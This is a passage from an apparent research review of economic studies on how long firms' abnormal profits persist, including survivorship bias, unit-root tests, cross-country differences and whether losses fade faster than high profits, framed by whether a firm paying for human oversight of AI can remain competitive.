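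Gschwandtner and Hirsch used the Arellano–Bond GMM method on 125 American food processors and a matched European sample, and still found less persistence than in other manufacturing. Competition in the food industry may therefore be unusually strong, even if the 2011 estimates exaggerated it. GMM has a more basic limitation for studying firms that pay for human oversight. It estimates one λ for the whole panel but not each firm's p, where a recurring cost would appear.

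### Survivors

Gschwandtner compared the 85 American survivors with the 72 companies that left the market. All 72 had been among the 500 largest in 1950 and had at least ten years of figures. The table shows where each third of each sample started and where the model projects it will settle, as a percentage above or below the norm.

| Group, by initial profit | Survivors, start | Survivors, long run | Leavers, start | Leavers, long run |
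|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | +47 | +35 | +45 | +9 |
| Middle | +5 | +9 | −5 | −19 |
| Lowest | −30 | −14 | −37 | −41 |

The most profitable leavers lost most of their advantage, while the least profitable ones fell slightly further behind. Of the 72 leavers, 27 (38 percent) had a long-run projected profit significantly below the norm, compared with 11 of the 85 survivors (13 percent). Another nine leavers had a projected profit significantly above the norm. Most companies leave through mergers and acquisitions, so buyers may have wanted some of the leavers for their profits.

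A sample of survivors makes high profits look more durable than they are and lasting low profits look rarer. It also makes λ look higher, since estimates average 0.34 for survivors and 0.19 for leavers (0.23 in the paper's tables). Short-record error explains some of that difference. If the true λ were 0.38 in both groups and the leavers had 20 pairs of years on average, the estimates would be 0.34 for survivors and 0.27 for leavers.

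Gschwandtner also kept only companies whose profits passed a statistical test for returning to a stable level. This excluded about 40 percent of the survivors remaining after extreme cases were removed, and most of the leavers. Companies whose profits drift for a long time are the most likely to fail such a test, so excluding them should make persistence look too low. The effect seems to have been small among survivors, since the full set of 187 gave similar results.

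The European food study left another gap in its sample by removing the highest and lowest 5 percent of profit rates in each year. It required data for all 13 years from each firm, so one extreme year excluded a firm. The sample therefore could not include firms whose profit rates were far above their rivals' year after year.

The surviving companies give too favorable a picture for a company that pays for oversight, because lasting low profits were about three times as common among the companies that left the sample. This comparison does not show that low profits caused the exits, and a company can also leave the sample because another company buys it and keeps its practices.

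Mundt, Alfarano and Milaković (2021), in *Survival and the ergodicity of corporate profitability*, find that differences between surviving companies become irrelevant in the long run. That is hard to reconcile with the gap between the highest and lowest thirds of Gschwandtner's survivors. The disagreement depends partly on which statistical tests one trusts.

### The choice of norm

Adding a constant to the norm changes p but not λ. If the norm is 2 points higher in every year, every firm's abnormal profit and p are 2 points lower, but the line fitted to its data has the same slope as before.

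Gschwandtner used the economy-wide median, taken from a database of more than 15,500 companies, as the norm for profit. She warned against using the sample's own average, because it hides any abnormal profit that the whole sample shares. The average survivor's profit was heading for a level 10 percent above the norm, and the average leaver's for a level 17 percent below it. Measuring each group against its own average would have hidden that difference.

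Subtracting the industry's average profit rate removes more than subtracting the economy's. Suppose a firm earns 14 percent, its industry averages 13 percent, and the whole economy averages 9 percent. The firm's abnormal profit is 5 points measured against the economy and 1 point measured against its industry. Using the industry average, as Gschwandtner and Hirsch did in 2016, makes p smaller wherever some industries stay more profitable than others. It can also change λ. A slump that hits every firm in an industry and takes years to pass counts as a slowly fading loss when measured against the economy's average, but disappears when measured against the industry's.

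The economy's norm is better for judging whether investors will move their money elsewhere, while the industry's norm is better for judging whether a firm that pays for human oversight will lose ground to rivals that do not.

Many studies divide the lead by the average, which adds another distortion. Firm A's 7-point lead from the first example counts as 0.78 when the average is 9 percent, but as 1.17 if a recession lowers the average to 6 percent. The measure stays higher until the recession ends, even though the lead has not changed.

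### Publication bias

Researchers and journals may prefer to publish statistically significant results. Suppose the true λ is 0.2 in every industry. A large study with a standard error of 0.05 will usually find a significant λ near 0.2, but a small study with a standard error of 0.15 needs an estimate of about 0.3 to reach significance. If insignificant results go unpublished, the published small studies will mostly report values that are too high.

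A meta-regression treats each published estimate as a data point and tests for this pattern by checking whether less precise studies report larger effects. It also includes study features, such as country and method, to see which ones affect the estimates. Hirsch ran one on the 36 papers on profit persistence. The estimates varied more than chance would explain, which suggested that significant results of either sign were more likely to be published. The regression then showed that the bias particularly favors findings of persistent profits, which contradict the textbook model of perfect competition. This bias probably makes the published estimates too high, along with the "mediocre" average persistence that Hirsch reports.

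This bias pushes in the opposite direction from the short-record error, which makes the estimates that authors choose among too low. The net effect may differ between groups of studies, because Hirsch found that the estimates depend on the method, as well as on the period and whether the country is a developing one. The IDEAS database lists no later meta-analysis of profit persistence among the papers citing Hirsch. The newer studies it lists mostly cover single industries, including Norwegian campsites.

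## Do differences in profit between firms ever disappear?

Mueller concluded from 23 years of profit figures that many firms' profits settle permanently above or below the norm. Economists have since tested this with longer records and other methods, with differing results. Some found that even more firms stay away from the norm than Mueller's method suggests. Others could not show that profits return to any level, and one group found that the profits of long-lived firms all return to the same level.

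### Gaps that last

In the standard model, each firm's long-run profit level never changes. Cable and Gschwandtner compared it with a structural time-series model, in which the level can drift. The structural model splits a firm's abnormal profit into a smooth trend, up to three cycles, a part that fades from year to year, and noise. The cycles start from lengths of 5, 12 and 20 years and can capture swings such as the rise and decline of a product. They then tested whether each firm's trend was significantly above or below the norm in 1999, the last year of their data.

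They applied both methods to the same 156 American manufacturers, all of them survivors from the 500 largest in 1950. The table shows how many firms fell into each combination.

| Trend in 1999 (structural model) | Long-run level above norm (standard model) | No significant gap (standard model) | Long-run level below norm (standard model) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the norm | 33 | 22 | 0 | 55 |
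| No significant gap | 5 | 35 | 8 | 48 |
| Below the norm | 1 | 26 | 26 | 53 |
| Total | 39 | 83 | 34 | 156 |

Profits differ significantly from the norm for 73 firms (46.8 percent) in the standard model and 108 firms (nearly 70 percent) in the structural model. Chance alone would produce about 8. The two models agree on 94 firms. Of the other 62, 48 had a trend away from the norm in 1999 but no significant long-run gap in the standard model.

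Most of the disagreement seems to come from firms whose profits changed direction. The profits of Arvin Industries, a car-parts maker, rose past the norm and were still rising at the end of the century. The standard model shows no significant long-run gap from the norm for Arvin, because its weaker and stronger years partly cancel out and the swings make the estimate imprecise. The profits of Thomas & Betts, which makes electrical components, stayed above the norm until 1993 and then declined. The standard model still projects lasting high profits for the firm, but the structural trend was back near the norm by 1999.

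Cable and Gschwandtner also considered a simpler explanation, that some firms were still moving toward their projected level in 1999, but it accounted for little. The structural model also fits somewhat better. When they held back two years of figures and predicted them with both models, the structural model came closer for 100 of the 156 firms, and for 45 of the 62 on which the methods disagree. Neither model predicted well, though, and a statistical test rejected the standard model's predictions for 87 firms and the structural model's for 75.

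The 70 percent figure also depends on judgment. Cable and Gschwandtner ran four versions of the structural model, and only 63 firms fell into the same category in all four. They classified another 53 using simple rules and the remaining 40 case by case. The tractor maker Deere's classification depended on how they treated two unusual years.

A trend away from the norm in 1999 is also a weaker finding than a permanent gap, since Arvin had been at the norm earlier. The structural results show that fifty years of competition did not make these companies' profits converge, but a company above the norm in 1999 may not have been above it in 1970. Gschwandtner tested for permanent gaps among her 85 surviving companies by forcing the standard model to give every firm the same long-run profit level. She could easily reject this restriction, with a test statistic of 3.35 against a threshold of 1.36,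 and she also rejected it for the 72 companies that left the market.

Under a stricter standard of proof, far fewer firms count as exceptional. *Good, great, or lucky?* (2010) looked for companies whose return on assets stayed above that of their peers. Among tens of thousands of companies, some will outperform for years by luck, and more will if one good year tends to follow another. After allowing for both, the best estimate was 262 exceptional firms, or 0.5 percent. But this counts only firms that can be shown to be superior, and a firm with a modest lasting advantage would rarely qualify.

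### Profits with no level to return to

Everything so far assumes that λ is below 1. If it is exactly 1, the standard equation becomes

π(t) = π(t−1) + u(t)

so this year's abnormal profit is last year's plus new luck, and a windfall of 3 points raises the expected profit in every later year by 3 points. Economists call this a unit root or a random walk. It differs from slow convergence, in which the 3 points do fade, even if it takes decades.

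The usual check is the Dickey–Fuller test, in which researchers assume a unit root unless the data give strong evidence against one. Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner, in *The competitive environment hypothesis revisited*, ran it on the same 156 manufacturers and could not reject a unit root for 55 of them. That does not make the 55 random walks, because the test is weak. With 50 yearly figures and a true λ of 0.8, it gives the right answer only about a third of the time. The average λ across all 156 firms was 0.565. (Gschwandtner's lower average of 0.34 came from firms that had passed this test.)

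Panel tests gain power by combining many firms, but rejecting a unit root in a panel shows only that not every firm has one. Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner describe a sample of 335 British firms in which one pair of researchers found unit roots for 76 to 81 percent. Another team applied a panel test to the same data and strongly rejected a unit root. Both results can be right, because a small share of firms with converging profits may be enough for the panel test to reject.

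Panel tests can also count one event many times. Suppose 100 firms all lose money in 2009 and recover in 2010. If a test treats the firms as independent, it counts 100 returns to normal, although there was only one recession. Canarella, Miller and Nourayi (2012), in *Firm Profitability*, examined how much this matters using 1,092 listed American firms from 2001 to 2010. They divided the firms into ten sectors and measured profit as return on assets, on shareholders' equity and on invested capital.

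Canarella and colleagues found a return to the mean almost everywhere with ordinary panel tests. One test rejected a unit root in every sector for every measure, and the other failed to do so only for utilities. They had already subtracted each sector's average profit, but this completely removes the effect of a recession only if it hits every firm equally. They therefore used a test by the economist Hashem Pesaran, which includes the sector's average profit in each firm's equation and lets each firm respond to it differently.

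This reversed most of the results. Ten sectors, three measures and two versions of the equation (with and without a time trend) make 60 cases. The table shows the number of cases in which Pesaran's test rejected a unit root at the 5 percent level.

| Data | Unit root rejected, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| All firms, 2001–10 | 8 |
| Same, with the most extreme profit rates pulled in | 12 |
| 2001–07 only | 26 |

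If every sector had a unit root, the test would still reject about 3 of the 60 by chance. It rejected 8, which is not much higher. Canarella and colleagues took this as evidence against the idea that competition removes differences in profit, though they called their findings "suggestive, but not conclusive". But a test with too little data would also produce few rejections. Each firm has ten yearly figures, of which eight remain after allowing for lags, and the equation estimates at least six numbers from them. The financial crisis adds to the problem, since a sudden break in a series can look like a permanent shift. Leaving out 2008 to 2010 more than tripled the number of rejections.

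A milder possibility is that profits wander within limits. Entering a market costs money, so outsiders may ignore a profit rate only slightly above normal, and a firm may put up with one slightly below it. If newcomers arrive only when profit rates exceed 14 percent, for example, and firms leave only when they earn less than 5 percent, nothing pushes a rate between those limits up or down. Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner fitted a model of this kind to the 55 firms that had failed the Dickey–Fuller test. It did significantly better than a random walk for 21 firms, and better by a looser standard for 33. The typical band ran from about the 30th to the 80th percentile of profit rates. Using the band model where it fitted better lowered the average λ of the whole sample from 0.565 to 0.511.

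A band would mean that a moderate cost for human oversight puts no pressure on a firm to shut down, though rivals with lower costs could still take its customers.

Luck may also fade at a rate that slows down over time. In the standard model with a λ of 0.4, 40 percent of a windfall is left after one year and about 0.01 percent after ten. In a long-memory process, 40 percent may be left after one year but 11 percent after ten. Gschwandtner and Hauser (2008), in *Modelling profit series*, found that such processes describe 35.5 percent of the 156 series well. They classed 54 percent as nonstationary, meaning that the series do not vary stably around a level. In models of this type, a nonstationary series can still return to its earlier level, but very slowly.

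If profit rates followed a true random walk, they would also spread ever further apart, which those of large surviving companies do not. If yearly luck had a standard deviation of 4 points and nothing pulled profits back, firms that started out equal would have profit rates with a standard deviation of 20 points after 25 years and 28 after 50.

### One level for all survivors

Mundt and colleagues found almost the same spread of profit rates in every year from 1980 to 2012 among the 498 American companies that were in their data throughout. The median was about 9.5 percent a year, and the average distance from it was 5.8 percentage points. Their profit rate is operating income divided by assets, before interest and taxes, so it is higher than rates based on net income. These companies were 9.5 percent of the firms in the data but held on average 72 percent of the assets.

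The stable spread does not show that firms share a profit level, because the same firms could be at the top every year. Mundt and colleagues therefore compared each firm's 33 yearly profit rates with the rates of all surviving firms in a single year. If firms have no lasting differences, each firm passes through the whole range of outcomes over time, a property they call ergodicity, and the two sets of rates should look alike. They measured the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For example, if a firm earned less than 9.5 percent in 80 percent of its years, while half of all firms did so in 1995, the gap is at least 30 percentage points.

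When the comparison was repeated for every year, only 34 of the 498 firms (6.8 percent) differed significantly in more than 30 of the 33 comparisons, and about 25 firms would do so by chance. Nine firms were too extreme to be explained by chance. They included Texas Pacific Land, a land trust with little competition, and St. Jude Medical, which earned well above the median until Abbott Laboratories bought it in 2017.

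The test can miss lasting differences, however. With 33 yearly figures and 498 firms, the usual threshold for significance is a gap of about 24 percentage points. That threshold assumes that one year's profit is unrelated to the next, but a firm whose profits change slowly can stay high for a decade by luck. Mundt and colleagues corrected for this by simulating firms that share one level. The more slowly a firm's profits change, the larger the gap needed for significance, up to several times the usual threshold. A firm that beat the median in all 33 years would have a gap of at least 50 points, but if its profits changed little from year to year, the test could still fail to distinguish it from an ordinary firm with a long run of luck. The abstract's wording, "cannot reject", is therefore accurate.

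Mundt and colleagues also examined whether a firm's typical profit rate depends on its characteristics. The table shows the correlation between each characteristic and the firm's median profit rate, holding the other characteristics constant. Tobin's q is roughly the value investors place on a firm divided by the recorded value of its assets.

| Years in the data | Size | Market share | Sales growth | Tobin's q |
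|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–17 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| 18–25 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 26–32 | −0.04 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| 33 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.62 |

Shorter-lived firms clearly differ from one another. Larger firms and those with a bigger market share earned more, and large losses remained common among new firms for more than twenty years after entry. Among the 498 survivors, size and market share had almost no link to profit, but Tobin's q did. The survivors that investors valued much more highly had higher profits over the whole period. This is hard to reconcile with the firms being identical, although investors would also pay more for a temporary lead that fades slowly.

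The database probably left out many firms that existed in 1980 and later disappeared. Of the 543 firms it contains for 1980, 498, or 92 percent, were still there in 2012, whereas only 583 of Mueller's 1,000 large companies were still independent after 22 years. Leaving those firms out would make the survivors more alike than large firms were at the time. The market-share correlation also drops sharply, from 0.27 for firms with 26 to 32 years of data to 0.07 for those with 33, which suggests that the survivors differ from other old firms in more than age.

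Other data do not show profit rates reaching a common level either. *Profit rate dynamics in US manufacturing*, which covers whole industries from 1987 to 2015, found that profit rates converged somewhat, mostly because two industries lost unusually high profits, but it found no standard rate of return. *The Changing Structure of Corporate Profits* (Frank and Gao, 2025) found that the largest fifth of listed American firms became more profitable relative to the median firm over the past half century.

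### Can all three be right?

These findings cannot all be literally true. A firm cannot have its own permanent profit level and also share one with every other firm, and if profits follow a random walk, they have no such level. Differences between the samples do not explain the conflict. The 156 firms and the 498 firms are all large American companies that lasted for decades, and the periods studied overlap by 20 years. The 1,092 firms are more varied, but each had to last ten years to be included.

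Much of the conflict comes from the tests' starting assumptions. The Dickey–Fuller and Pesaran tests assume that profits never return to a long-run level, while Mundt and colleagues assume that all surviving firms share one level. Each assumption is kept unless the data contradict it, and slow-moving profits rarely contradict either one. The standard model, by contrast, reports too many permanent gaps if a firm's profits combine quick yearly shocks with a slow drift. It mixes the two into a single moderate λ and so underestimates how far the drift can carry a firm.

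Suppose a firm has a profit advantage of 5 points that shrinks by 3 percent a year, while other changes in its profit fade within a year or two. Half of the advantage is left after 23 years, and about 1 point after 50. A researcher with ten years of data could not distinguish this advantage from a random walk, and one with 20 years of data would probably conclude that it was permanent. Over a century it would almost disappear.

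This slow drift fits most of the evidence, including the firms whose trends changed direction in Cable and Gschwandtner's data. Past investments are a plausible cause. *The Evolution of Technology Portfolios and Firm Profitability* (2026), a study of European power companies, notes that equipment lasts a long time and that firms cannot fully undo past investments, so old choices limit what they can do now. A few firms probably do have permanent advantages, as the land trust suggests. For the rest, the evidence that profit gaps last for decades is much stronger than the evidence that they last forever.

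Whether profit gaps close slowly or never close matters less for a firm that pays for human oversight of AI, because a gap that takes 23 years to halve is close to permanent for its managers. If surviving firms really do end up at the same level of profit, the firm would have to make up for its oversight cost elsewhere or eventually leave the market.

But the survivor data could easily fail to reveal a moderate cost. With the spread that Mundt and colleagues found, a firm that permanently earned 2 points less than the others would show a gap of about 16 percentage points in their test, well under even the usual threshold of 24. Firms can also take a very long time to leave the market. Mundt and colleagues cite Comprehensive Care, one of the nine outliers, as an example of how the market removes firms that stay far from the common level. It lost money in at least half of the years from 1980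 to 2012, but didn't file for bankruptcy until 2020.

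## Do profits converge faster in some countries than in others?

Most of the evidence so far comes from American companies. If competition makes profits converge, λ should be lower in countries where firms compete harder. Glen and colleagues found low values among 339 large listed companies in seven developing countries (the firms in their country tables add up to 336). Economists used to expect high values in such countries, because governments there often keep newcomers out, markets are small and transport is poor.

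They started from the 100 largest companies on each stock exchange and kept those with an unbroken record of more than ten years, mostly between 1980 and 1995. They measured after-tax profits relative to each country's average and compared the results with other economists' estimates for richer countries. The table gives the estimates for both groups of countries, along with a later one for Polish manufacturers from Puziak's *The Persistence of Abnormal Returns* (2017).

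The last column corrects each average for short records, using the same approximation as before. For the seven developing countries, the correction assumes 16 years of figures per firm. A dash means the approximation does not apply directly, because the researchers pooled firms, used GMM or reported only a range.

| Country | Years | Firms | Mean λ | Mean λ, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1947–77 | 51 | 0.488 | 0.59 |
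| Britain | 1948–77 | 243 | 0.482 | 0.58 |
| Britain | 1972–91 | 335 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| France | 1965–82 | 55 | 0.412 | 0.57 |
| West Germany | 1961–81 | 28 | 0.410 | 0.54 |
| West Germany | 1961–82 | 299 | 0.485 | 0.62 |
| West Germany | 1961–81 | 283 | 0.509 | – |
| Canada | 1964–82 | 129 | 0.425 | 0.58 |
| Japan | 1964–82 | 376 | 0.465 | 0.62 |
| Japan | 1983–97 | 357 | 0.50–0.59 | – |
| United States | 1950–72 | 551 | 0.183 | 0.26 |
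| United States | 1970–89 | 12,986 | 0.540 | – |
| Poland | 2006–14 | 5,303 | 0.221 | – |
| Zimbabwe | 1980–95 | 40 | 0.421 | 0.61 |
| Malaysia | 1980–95 | 62 | 0.349 | 0.52 |
| Jordan | 1980–95 | 17 | 0.348 | 0.52 |
| South Korea | 1980–95 | 82 | 0.323 | 0.49 |
| India | 1980–95 | 40 | 0.229 | 0.37 |
| Mexico | 1980–95 | 39 | 0.222 | 0.36 |
| Brazil | 1980–95 | 56 | 0.013 | 0.10 |

Geroski and Jacquemin used their model of the threat of entry to estimate persistence at 0.488 in Britain, 0.412 in France and 0.410 in West Germany. They suggested that antitrust policy and national regulation might explain the differences in convergence speed. But the differences are small, with a half-life of about 12 months in Britain and 9 in Germany. The British firms also had 29 years of figures and the French only 18, so the short-record error lowers the French estimate more. Correcting for this error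 gives 0.59, 0.57 and 0.54. The other two German samples cover nearly the same years and give 0.485 and 0.509, so the choice of German firms changes the estimate more than the choice between these three countries.

### The gap between developing and richer countries

Profits converged faster in the seven developing countries, where λ averaged about 0.27, compared with 0.46 in the richer ones. Only 35 firms in the developing countries (10 percent) had a long-run projected profit significantly above or below their country's average, and chance alone would produce about 17. In seven samples from richer countries, 30 to 50 percent of firms had one. The correlation between initial and long-run profit averaged 0.15 in the developing countries and 0.40 in the richer ones.

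Short records explain part of the gap in λ. The uncorrected average for developing countries is about 40 percent lower than the one for richer countries, and Glen and colleagues report that correcting for the length of the series reduces the gap to about 30 percent. The approximation in the table also gives 30 percent if every firm in the developing countries had 16 years of figures. Their average then rises from 0.27 to 0.42, and the average for richer countries rises from 0.46 to 0.60 with their typical 21 years. But if most firms in the developing countries had only 11 years, the minimum, their average would rise to 0.53 and the gap would shrink to about 12 percent. Leaving out Brazil removes about a third of the gap that remains after the 16-year correction, since the average for the other six developing countries is 0.32 before correction and 0.48 after it.

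By one comparison, profits seem to converge more in the richer countries, where firms' long-run projected profits are less spread out than their initial profits. Some economists see this as a sign that competition pulls firms together. In three of the seven developing countries, the projected profits are more spread out than the initial ones. Glen and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from either result. Initial profits include a year's luck, which the long-run projection leaves out, and over a short period the spread at the end still depends on the spread at the start. Imprecise projections also add to the spread, especially when λ is close to 1.

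### Competition, volatility or bad accounts?

Glen and colleagues think that competition in developing countries may really be more intense. New firms there often need less money to enter a market, because products are simpler and established firms are less protected by advertising, patents and trademarks. Fast growth attracts entrants, and large conglomerates can move into new industries more easily than a new firm can. Some governments also made firms compete for their help. Factory data partly support this view. In South Korea and Taiwan, new entrants captured 33 and 44 percent of the market over five years, compared with 10 percent in the United States. Yearly job turnover was 27 percent in Chile and 31 percent in Morocco, but 19 percent in the United States.

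But those figures describe all of manufacturing, while the λ estimates cover only the largest listed companies. South Korea, which had so much entry, has a λ of 0.323, above the average for the seven countries. Some of the government measures could also lower λ without competition. A price ceiling, for example, cuts a high profit short even if the firm has no rivals. The earlier *How Intensive Is Competition in the Emerging Markets?* (Singh, Matthias and Glen, 1999) made the weaker and more defensible claim that competition was no less intense in developing countries than in advanced ones.

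Another explanation is that developing economies are more volatile. Glen and colleagues reply that larger shocks make estimates of λ less precise but not systematically lower, which is true if every disturbance fades at the same rate. But suppose half the variance in a firm's abnormal profit comes from a part with a λ of 0.6, and the other half from events that affect only one year, such as a devaluation that helps exporters and hurts importers. The estimated λ would be about 0.3. A country with more one-off shocks would therefore have a lower estimated λ even if its firms competed no harder. Subtracting the country's average does not remove these shocks, because they affect firms differently.

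Noise from bad accounts could have the same effect. Glen and colleagues consider this unlikely, because their firms are the largest on each exchange and the figures for Brazil and Mexico, two of the most inflation-prone countries, are adjusted for inflation. But Brazil and Mexico have the two lowest values of λ, which would happen by chance one time in 21. The adjustments may therefore add noise of their own, though seven countries are too few to be sure.

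Later work on other emerging economies does not settle the question. Stephan and Tsapin (2008), in *Persistence and Determinants of Firm Profit in Emerging Markets*, studied about 3,000 Ukrainian companies from 1999 to 2006. They expected firms to understate their profits, so they relied mainly on the price-cost margin (revenue minus costs, divided by revenue). They sorted firms into five equal classes and counted how many changed class each year. A firm in the top or bottom class had about a 40 percent chance of staying there the next year, compared with 20 percent if profits were pure luck. Stephan and Tsapin concluded that persistence was moderate and no lower than in richer countries. However, their method treats all firms alike, so a permanently more profitable firm counts as persistent even if its temporary profits fade immediately.

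Puziak's estimate for Poland, 0.221, is lower than the values of about 0.4 that he cites for developed countries, and he concludes that Polish manufacturing is rather competitive. But he used GMM, while most of the other values come from fitting a separate line to each firm. The GMM estimates in Eklund and Lappi imply a λ of about 0.24 for 30 OECD countries, almost the same as Poland's. Puziak also cites a 2015 study by Growth Analysis, a Swedish government agency, which found values from 0.42 to 0.89 in 33 OECD countries. The two sets of OECD results cover many of the same countries, yet they differ by much more than rich and developing countries do in the table.

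### Regulation

Eklund and Lappi tested Geroski and Jacquemin's suggestion directly, using data on about 19,000 listed firms from 1998 to 2013. They used the OECD's index of product market regulation, which rates how far a country's laws restrict competition on a scale from 0 to 6. In their sample it ranged from 0.91 in the Netherlands to 2.71 in Greece. The OECD surveys governments only every five years, so Eklund and Lappi filled in the years between. They then added the index to the standard equation to test whether stricter rules raise the level of profits, and added the index multiplied by last year's profit to test whether stricter rules change λ.

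In the main estimates, one more point on the regulation index raised the profit rate by 0.88 percentage points but raised λ by only 0.017, which was not statistically significant. Eklund and Lappi concluded that regulation raises permanent rents without changing how fast temporary profits fade. However, the estimate for λ is imprecise and is compatible with anything from a fall of 0.09 to a rise of 0.13 per point. The effect on profits came from state control of business and from barriers to trade and investment. Barriers to entrepreneurship, such as paperwork for start-ups and protection for existing firms, had no effect, which is odd if entry is the main force that removes abnormal profits.

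Estimates in the appendix that use firm effects instead of GMM give different results. Each extra point on the index raises λ by a significant 0.066, while the effect on the level of profits disappears (it returns, at 0.32, when the index is lagged by a year). Differences in record length may explain the result for λ. The sample has about seven observations per firm in Britain, which has light regulation, and about nine in South Korea, which has strict regulation. Nickell bias is therefore larger in Britain and could make its λ look roughly 0.08 lower than South Korea's. That is more than the 0.05 difference that the regulation estimate implies between the two countries.

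The same two economists also ranked 18 EU members by average λ, using 4,665 listed companies from 1995 to 2013. The United Kingdom, Portugal, Sweden and Germany had the lowest averages. The Czech Republic had the highest, at 0.539, followed by Greece, Spain and Estonia at just under 0.5. This ranking is fragile because it includes firms with as few as five years of figures, and Estonia has only 17 companies while the United Kingdom has 1,444. A pooled panel with firm effects produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.66 with the first. Regulation doesn't explain the order very well. Portugal and the Czech Republic have almost the same average regulation score (2.13 and 2.15) but are near opposite ends of the list.

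The strongest evidence that competition speeds up convergence comes from *Market Competition, Earnings Management, and Persistence in Accounting Profitability Around the World* (Healy, Serafeim and colleagues, 2014), which covers 48,465 firms in 49 countries from 1997 to 2008. Healy and colleagues predicted a normal profit rate for each firm from its size, debt, dividends, market value, industry and country. On average, 26 percent of the gap between a firm's actual and predicted rates closed in the following year.

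The competition rating combines measures such as tariffs, rules on foreign firms and the ease of doing business, some of them from surveys of executives. In the five countries with the least competitive product markets, 20 percent of the gap closed each year, compared with 34 percent in the five most competitive. A firm with a profit rate of 17 percent could expect it to fall to 5 percent in seven years in the first group and in four years in the second. The difference is smaller between less extreme countries. Convergence was about 11 percent faster in a country at the 75th percentile of product market competition than in one at the 25th, which cuts the half-life from 2.3 years to about 2.0. Efficient capital markets also sped up convergence, but by less.

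Healy and colleagues also tested whether profits converge at a different speed where managers adjust reported profits more. Their index of this earnings management was not significant overall once they included competition, although it had opposite effects for firms with high and low profits.

Their measure differs from λ, however. The predicted profit rate explains only about 20 percent of the differences between firms, so many lasting advantages remain in the gap and make it seem to close slowly. Faster closing in competitive countries could therefore mean that temporary profits fade sooner, that permanent differences between firms are smaller, or both. Healy and colleagues caution that other national characteristics associated with competition may explain the results.

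### Why λ is a poor ranking of countries

Judged by λ, the United States looks more competitive in 1950–72 than every developing country in the table except Brazil, even though the profits of nearly half its firms settled away from the norm. In 1970–89, it looks less competitive by this measure than all seven developing countries. Glen and colleagues also found only weak correlations, from 0.11 to 0.30, between λ and long-run projected profit across the firms in each developing country.

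Subtracting a country's average also hides any profit common to all its firms, such as a gain from tariffs. Eklund and Lappi could detect an effect of regulation on the level of profits because they instead subtracted the average of their whole 30-country sample.

A low λ can even reflect a lack of competition. In the EU data, public administration and agriculture had the lowest λ of any sector. Public administration consists mainly of publicly owned firms, which face pressure not to report high profits, and EU governments subsidize farming heavily.

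In Puziak's data on Polish firms, the correlation between profit rates in different years keeps falling as the years get further apart. It averages 0.53 for profit rates one year apart, 0.43 for two years, 0.32 for four and 0.17 for eight. If the firms had fixed long-run profit rates and a λ of 0.22, the correlation would level off once the years were about three apart. The continued fall looks like the slow drift in the long American records, which a single λ does not capture.

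For a company that pays for human oversight of AI, the level of profits in its country probably matters more than λ. If Eklund and Lappi's main estimate is right, profit rates under the strictest and lightest regulation in their sample differ by about 1.6 percentage points in the first year and about 2 in the long run. The long-run difference is enough to cover an oversight cost of 2 percent of assets, although the estimates with firm effects suggest a much smaller difference or none. Rivals without oversight would earn the same extra profit, so it could keep the company solvent but would not stop them from undercutting its prices.

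## Do losses fade faster than high profits?

The standard model uses the same λ for a firm's good and bad years. But different forces act on high and low profits, so they may fade at different speeds. Data on British and American companies suggest that losses fade faster than high profits, at least among firms that stay in the data.

### Why the speeds could differ

High profits fall mostly because other firms compete for them. A rival has to notice the profit, decide that it will last, raise money and build capacity, and the profitable firm defends its position in the meantime. Low profits prompt the firm itself to act. Managers can close a losing plant or cut staff within months, and owners can replace managers who don't. If that fails, another company may buy the firm, or the firm may close.

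Low profits can also be slow to recover. A steel mill is worth little for any other use, so its owners may accept a poor return for years because selling it would bring in even less. Economic theory therefore doesn't settle whether low profits recover faster than high profits fade.

Accounting can make losses look shorter-lived than they are, because accountants record expected losses early and expected gains only when they arrive. Suppose a firm earns $27 million on $300 million of assets, or 9 percent. One of its plants turns out to earn $2.7 million a year less than expected, permanently. At a 9 percent return, that makes the plant worth $30 million less. The firm writes off the $30 million at once and reports a loss of $5.7 million. From the next year on, it earns $24.3 million on $270 million of assets, which is 9 percent again.

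If the plant had earned $2.7 million more, the accountants would not have raised its recorded value, and the firm would have reported 9.9 percent every year. The accounting therefore makes bad news look like a one-year loss and equally large good news look like a lasting profit.

### A model with two speeds

The simplest way to allow for a difference is to let λ depend on whether last year's abnormal profit was positive or negative:

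π(t) = λ₊π(t−1) + u(t) if π(t−1) was above zero

π(t) = λ₋π(t−1) + u(t) if π(t−1) was below zero

Researchers fit one line, with slope λ₊, to the years that follow a profit above the norm and another, with slope λ₋, to the years that follow a profit below it. Suppose λ₊ is 0.7 and λ₋ is 0.4. Firm G starts 10 points above the norm and firm H starts 10 points below it, and neither has any further good or bad luck.

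| Year | Firm G | Firm H |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10 | −10 |
| 1 | +7 | −4 |
| 2 | +4.9 | −1.6 |
| 3 | +3.4 | −0.6 |
| 5 | +1.7 | −0.1 |

The half-life is 1.9 years for firm G's profit and 0.8 years for firm H's loss. Fitting a single λ to both firms would give about 0.55, which is too low for G and too high for H.

The two speeds also affect a firm's average profit. Suppose a firm has good and bad years, and its luck averages out to zero. Its gains last longer than its losses, so with these values of λ its positive gaps add up to twice its negative ones in the long run. The firm earns more than the norm on average without any permanent advantage, and a researcher using the standard model would probably estimate a positive p. Not every firm can earn more than the norm on average if the norm is the average of all firms.

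### Estimates for British and American firms

Benito (2001), in *'Oscillate Wildly'*, a Bank of England working paper, tested whether low profits fade faster than high ones, using the accounts of 2,129 listed British companies from 1974 to 1998. On average, almost three-quarters of the companies in the most profitable fifth were still there a year later, compared with two-thirds of those in the least profitable fifth. The difference is modest, but more detailed estimates also showed that low profits fade faster in every industry. Benito concluded that earlier studies had probably understated how long high profits last.

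Benito could not tell whether the difference in speed came from competition or from companies spreading good results over more years than bad ones. The difference was largest in energy and water supply, where regulators had to make sure that companies could finance their work, so the regulators may have caused some of the quick recoveries there. In Ukraine, Stephan and Tsapin found no such difference between the most and least profitable fifths of companies.

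McMillan and Wohar (2011), in *Profit persistence revisited*, estimated separate values of λ for profits above and below normal, using 57 British firms from 1980 to 2007. They found that profits above normal last longer, as Canarella and colleagues also report. McMillan and Wohar associate high profits with high barriers to entry and exit, and low profits with low barriers. Barriers that kept rivals out would be expected to raise λ₊, but recording losses early would produce the same pattern. The sample is also small.

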